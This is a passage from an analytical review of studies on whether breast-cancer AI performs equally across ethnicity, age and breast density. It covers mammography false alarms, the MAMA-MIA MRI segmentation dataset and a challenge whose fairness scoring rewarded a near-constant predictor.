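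The fall still matters, because looking only at cancers found at screening leaves out tumours that dense tissue hid completely. DenseBreast-info reports that 33% to 41% of the mammograms from women with interval cancers had the system's highest risk score, 10 out of 10. Some of those cancers might have been found earlier, but the study was retrospective, and radiologists may not act on every high score.

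The AUC also doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would cause. A system could have a lower AUC for women with dense breasts only because it missed more of their cancers, with no change in its false-positive rate. The Norwegian results are therefore better evidence about detection than about the false alarms measured at Duke.

The density groups depended on how the researchers measured density. Among examinations from Hologic machines, 6.7% fell in the densest group, compared with 3.3% from Siemens machines. The women differed too, since those screened with Hologic machines more often lived in cities, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In 18.5% of examinations, the system placed a woman's left and right breasts in different density groups. A comparison of racial groups by density would need a consistent rule for assigning these women to a single group.

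### Reporting ethnicity and density in the same evaluation

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a British evaluation covering 45,602 women, compares screening by two human readers with screening in which AI replaces the second reader. It reports results by ethnicity and density. The researchers observed no notable differences between the two arrangements in any subgroup.

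This is useful evidence about whether introducing AI would worsen existing inequalities, but it doesn't rule out a racial gap. If both arrangements caused 40% more false alarms in one ethnic group, the difference between the arrangements would be zero. The comparison also examines one characteristic at a time, so it doesn't show how false alarms vary by ethnicity among women with similar density.

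The results for missed cancers are limited because fewer than 300 women had cancer in 25 of the 29 subgroups. Among 83 women with cancer whose ethnicity was not specified, sensitivity was 6 percentage points lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

False alarms are easier to study because nearly every woman screened is free of cancer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 10% and 14%, a study needs about 1,030 women from each group. The Duke sample was large enough for this comparison overall, but not within every density category. At the BCSC's rates of breast density, only about 47 of its 1,261 Black women would have extremely dense breasts. A national screening programme could include enough women to make the comparison in each category if it recorded both ethnicity and density.

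## Outlining tumours on MRI across many hospitals

The models that raised false alarms at Emory and Duke searched mammograms for anything suspicious. Other models mark which voxels belong to the tumour in an MRI scan of a woman known to have cancer, so that doctors can measure it and plan treatment. Two studies used MAMA-MIA, a large public collection of such scans, to test whether these outlines are equally good for different women. One compared ethnic groups and the other levels of breast density, but neither did both.

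### The MAMA-MIA collection

*A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2024) combines scans of 1,506 American women from four public sources: the Duke MRI dataset and three studies of chemotherapy. Each woman was scanned before chemotherapy and had surgery after it.

| Source | Patients | White | African American | Asian | Other or unknown | Expert outlines made by correcting the machine's |
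|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-SPY 1 | 171 | 129 | 31 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| I-SPY 2 | 980 | 777 | 116 | 68 | 19 | 980 |
| Duke | 291 | 177 | 91 | 7 | 16 | 40 |
| NACT-Pilot | 64 | 45 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| All | 1,506 | 1,128 (74.9%) | 241 (16.0%) | 86 (5.7%) | 51 (3.4%) | 1,095 |

The team produced the outlines in four steps:

1. They placed a box around each tumour, using existing annotations where possible.
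2. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used network for outlining structures, on 331 scans that already had expert-approved outlines. The network then outlined the tumour inside each box.
3. Two radiologists graded every automatic outline as good, acceptable, poor or missed.
4. Sixteen experts, who did not see these grades, corrected the automatic outlines of 1,095 patients. The other 411 patients already had outlines drawn by experts.

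The automatic outlines are judged against the expert ones, but the two are not independent. If an expert overlooked an error while correcting an automatic outline, that error counts as correct. Also, 251 of the 331 training scans came from Duke, which supplied 38% of the African American patients but 16% of the White patients. Networks usually do better on scans they were trained on, so the automatic outlines may look more accurate for African American patients than they would at a new hospital.

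### An age gap in the automatic outlines

In October 2025, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, compared the automatic outlines with the expert ones by age and ethnicity. They used the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, and HD95, which measures the distance between the two boundaries after ignoring the worst 5% of errors. They also counted how many outlines in each group ranked in the best quarter of the collection. If the shares in two groups are p₁ and p₂, then

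demographic parity difference = |p₁ − p₂|

disparate impact ratio = smaller share ÷ larger share.

For Dice, the difference between the youngest and oldest women was 0.089 and the ratio was 0.70, so about 21% of the youngest women's outlines and 29% of the oldest women's were in the best quarter.

| Age | Mean Dice, automatic outlines | Mean Dice, network trained on equal age groups |
|---|---|---|
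| Up to 40 | 0.808 | 0.730 |
| 40 to 55 | 0.820 | 0.733 |
| Over 55 | 0.861 | 0.770 |
| Largest gap | 0.053 | 0.040 |

Age explained only about 1% of the variation in Dice scores, but its effect remained highly significant after Parikh and colleagues adjusted for the source of the scans. They then trained a new network on expert outlines from 349 women in each age group. The gap between the groups remained, so a shortage of young women in the training data does not explain it.

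The researchers suggest dense tissue as a possible cause, but did not measure density. In a follow-up, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), they found that the youngest women's tumours were on average 66% larger than the oldest women's. Larger structures tend to get higher Dice scores, so tumour size should have favoured the younger women. Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases left a gap of 0.036. Training on the automatic outlines instead of the expert ones widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.066, so developers who use one model's output to train another may make such disparities worse.

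### How pooling can hide an ethnic difference

Across the whole collection, Dice scores did not differ significantly between ethnic groups (P = 0.17), and the share of outlines in the best quarter differed by at most 3 percentage points between groups. Within I-SPY 2, the largest gap was 10 points. Parikh and colleagues conclude that pooling the sources hid the difference.

Pooling can do this when the groups are spread unevenly across sources. Suppose 27% of White patients and 17% of African American patients in I-SPY 2 have outlines in the best quarter, while at Duke the share is 40% in both groups. With the actual patient numbers from both sources, the pooled shares would be 29% for White patients and 27% for African American patients. The 10-point gap in I-SPY 2 would shrink to about 2 points because a much larger proportion of the African American patients came from Duke, where outlines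 were better. These rates are invented, but a high rate at Duke is plausible because the network trained on most of its scans.

The 10-point gap may also be due to chance. The paper does not identify the two groups being compared or report a significance test for the gap. If a quarter of outlines count as high-performing, the margin of error is about 10 points for the 68 Asian patients in I-SPY 2 and larger for the few patients in the "other" group. Comparing the best and worst of several groups exaggerates the gap further.

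The boundary measure, HD95, gave a different result. It was significantly worse in Asian patients (P = 0.005), with a disparate impact ratio of 0.52. Adjusting for source reduced the effect of ethnicity on HD95 by 64%, but on Dice by only 6%. Scan quality could explain part of the HD95 result, since 79% of the Asian patients came from I-SPY 2, where slices averaged 2.0 mm thick, compared with 1.1 mm at Duke.

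Parikh and colleagues call the remaining Dice difference "intrinsic bias", but this goes beyond their evidence. The difference was not significant before adjustment, so the fact that most of it remained afterwards does not show that it is real. They also did not adjust for individual hospitals. The four sources cover about 25 institutions, and patients from different ethnic groups may have attended different hospitals within I-SPY 2.

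These results also don't show that ethnicity makes no difference. Given how much Dice varied between patients, a test on the full collection would have an 80% chance of detecting a Dice gap of about 0.04 between African American and White patients, or 0.06 between Asian and White patients. It could easily miss smaller gaps.

### How the challenge scored fairness

*The MAMA-MIA Challenge* used the 1,506 American patients as training data for a competition and tested the models on patients from Europe. The organisers collected 574 scans from hospitals in Barcelona, Kaunas and Gdansk, and kept 516 of them for the final test. They ranked teams by

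combined score = (1 − λ) × performance + λ × fairness,

with λ = 0.5, so performance and fairness counted equally. (The paper's later discussion uses λ the other way round, with λ = 1 meaning performance alone.)

For outlining, performance is the average of Dice and 1 minus the boundary distance, which the organisers divided by 150 mm to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. For fairness, they considered age, menopausal status and breast density. They took the gap between the best and worst subgroup for each variable, averaged over the two measures, and then calculated

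fairness = 1 − average gap over the three variables.

The winning team, MIC, scored 0.819 for performance and 0.953 for fairness, which average to 0.886. The baseline, an nnU-Net trained on the same American data, scored 0.721 and 0.937.

The paper's text says 12 teams beat the baseline on both performance and fairness, but its leaderboard shows 11 out of 20. The twelfth, HWT@YCH, had a fairness score of 0.934, slightly below the baseline's. Even for the 11, better fairness is uncertain. The winner's 95% confidence interval for fairness was 0.905 to 0.965, which overlaps with the baseline's interval of 0.865 to 0.952.

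A model can also score high on fairness while outlining tumours poorly. One of the two teams with the highest fairness score, 0.962, had a Dice score of 0.610, compared with 0.687 for the baseline. The organisers note that a model can narrow the gap between groups by doing worse in the best-served group, without doing better in any other.

### No systematic difference by density

The organisers found no systematic difference in Dice by breast density, age or menopausal status. The top five teams did better than the bottom five in every subgroup. Tumour size mattered much more. The top five teams' mean Dice was 0.38 higher than the bottom five's for small tumours and 0.12 higher for large ones.

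The density result is less precise than it seems. The significance tests in the subgroup analysis compare strong teams with weak teams, not density categories with each other. The fairness score combines the density gap with two others. The winner's three gaps averaged 4.7 points, so its density gap could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 14 points.

Moderate gaps are hard to detect in small subgroups. The test set had only about 45 women under 40, so their mean Dice has a margin of error of about 0.06. The age gap that Parikh and colleagues found could therefore exist undetected in the European patients. A density category with a similar number of women would have the same problem.

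Dividing the patients further gives unstable results. *Divergence-Aware Training with Automatic Subgroup Mitigation for Breast Tumor Segmentation*, by Poeta, Vargas and colleagues, describes the model that finished fifth. After each round of training, their program identified subgroups whose Dice differed from the average and gave those patients more weight in the next round. The lowest published Dice for any combination of age and density was 0.158, in women aged 41 to 50 with almost entirely fatty breasts. This is the opposite of what one would expect if dense tissue obscured tumours, but the program accepted subgroups as small as 0.1% of the data, so the low score may come from one or two patients. Poeta and colleagues acknowledge that results for small subgroups may be unstable.

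### Predicting the response to chemotherapy

The competition's other task was to predict from the same scans whether chemotherapy would produce a pathologic complete response, meaning that doctors find no invasive cancer in the tissue removed at surgery. About 28% of the European patients had a complete response. The organisers measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, and fairness by how much the rates of true and false positives differed between subgroups.

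Only one of the 14 teams, PM, did significantly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 55.8% (P = 0.014). With 14 teams, that could be luck. PM ranked near the bottom because its results varied more between subgroups than those of the other top-performing teams. The winner, pimed-lab, had a balanced accuracy of 49.6% and identified only 1% of the women who had a complete response. It won because it predicted "no complete response" for almost everyone, so its results could not vary much between subgroups.

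Under this formula, a program that always predicted "no complete response" would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, perfect fairness and a combined score of 0.75, above the winner's 0.69. The organisers excluded constant predictions, but the formula still rewarded a model with nearly constant predictions. The organisers suggest that future competitions could require a minimum accuracy before fairness counts. The task provides no useful evidence about density, because a model that can barely predict the outcome can't show whether density makes prediction harder.

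### What the density result implies about race

If a model outlines tumours equally well at every density, a difference in density between racial groups can't by itself create a gap in outlining accuracy. Even a modest effect of density would create only a small gap. If Dice were 0.05 lower in dense breasts than in others, then with the BCSC's density grades, mean Dice would be about 0.01 lower in Asian women than in White women, and slightly higher in Black women than in White women.

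This does not show that models outline tumours equally well across racial groups, because the groups can differ in other ways that affect accuracy. In the competition, models outlined triple-negative tumours most accurately and luminal tumours least accurately. Since triple-negative tumours are more common in Black patients, a model could be worse for Black women with each type of tumour and still have a similar average Dice score in Black and White women. Differences in tumour size or scanner type between the groups could also hide or create a gap.

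The competition could not test directly for a racial gap, because the published description of the European patients does not include race. Many European health systems do not record it. In their proposal, *Advancing Generalizability and Fairness in Breast MRI Tumour Segmentation*, the organisers had already named age, menopausal status and density as their fairness groups. They explain that breast clinics routinely record these three and that they are related to cancer risk, hormones and breast tissue, but give no reason for leaving out race. Poeta and colleagues write that the competition's rules limited them to these variables, and list ethnicity as future work.

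Race is recorded for 99% of the American patients, so researchers could test the same models on them through cross-validation, in which each model outlines only scans left out of its training. If they also measured density on those scans, they could compare women of different races who have similar density and tumours.

### Why surrounding tissue may matter less on MRI

A tumour and dense tissue look alike on a mammogram, but they brighten by different amounts on contrast-enhanced MRI. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* explains that cancer usually stands out best from healthy tissue in the first scan after contrast, and that experts used this scan to draw the tumour outlines in the MAMA-MIA dataset.

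Subtracting the scan taken before contrast from the one taken after makes the difference between tumour and FGT clearer. Suppose a tumour and the FGT around it both have a signal of 100 before the injection, and the tumour rises to 200 while the FGT rises to 115. After subtraction, the tumour has a signal of 100 and the FGT only 15, however much FGT the breast contains. FME, the team that finished second, used only subtracted images.

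Normal tissue can still interfere when it brightens strongly. In *Computerized assessment of background parenchymal enhancement on breast dynamic contrast-enhanced-MRI*, radiologists graded BPE as moderate or marked in 92 of 350 scans of women with a lesion. BPE may therefore matter more than density for outlining on MRI, but neither MAMA-MIA study tested its effect on outlines. Density is a poor substitute for BPE, since computed BPE in Philadelphia differed slightly by race but not significantly by density.

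Outlining is also an easier task than detection, because every patient in the collection has a known tumour. The network that made the automatic outlines was given a box showing where to look. Its Dice score in cross-validation was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for a later network that Garrucho and colleagues trained on whole scans. The later network probably scored lower partly because it had to find the tumour, though the two networks also had different training data.

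The collection also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Experts excluded scans in which the tumour did not brighten enough to outline, and women with undiagnosed cancer could not be included. The collection has no healthy women, so it can't be used to test whether dense or strongly enhancing tissue causes false alarms.
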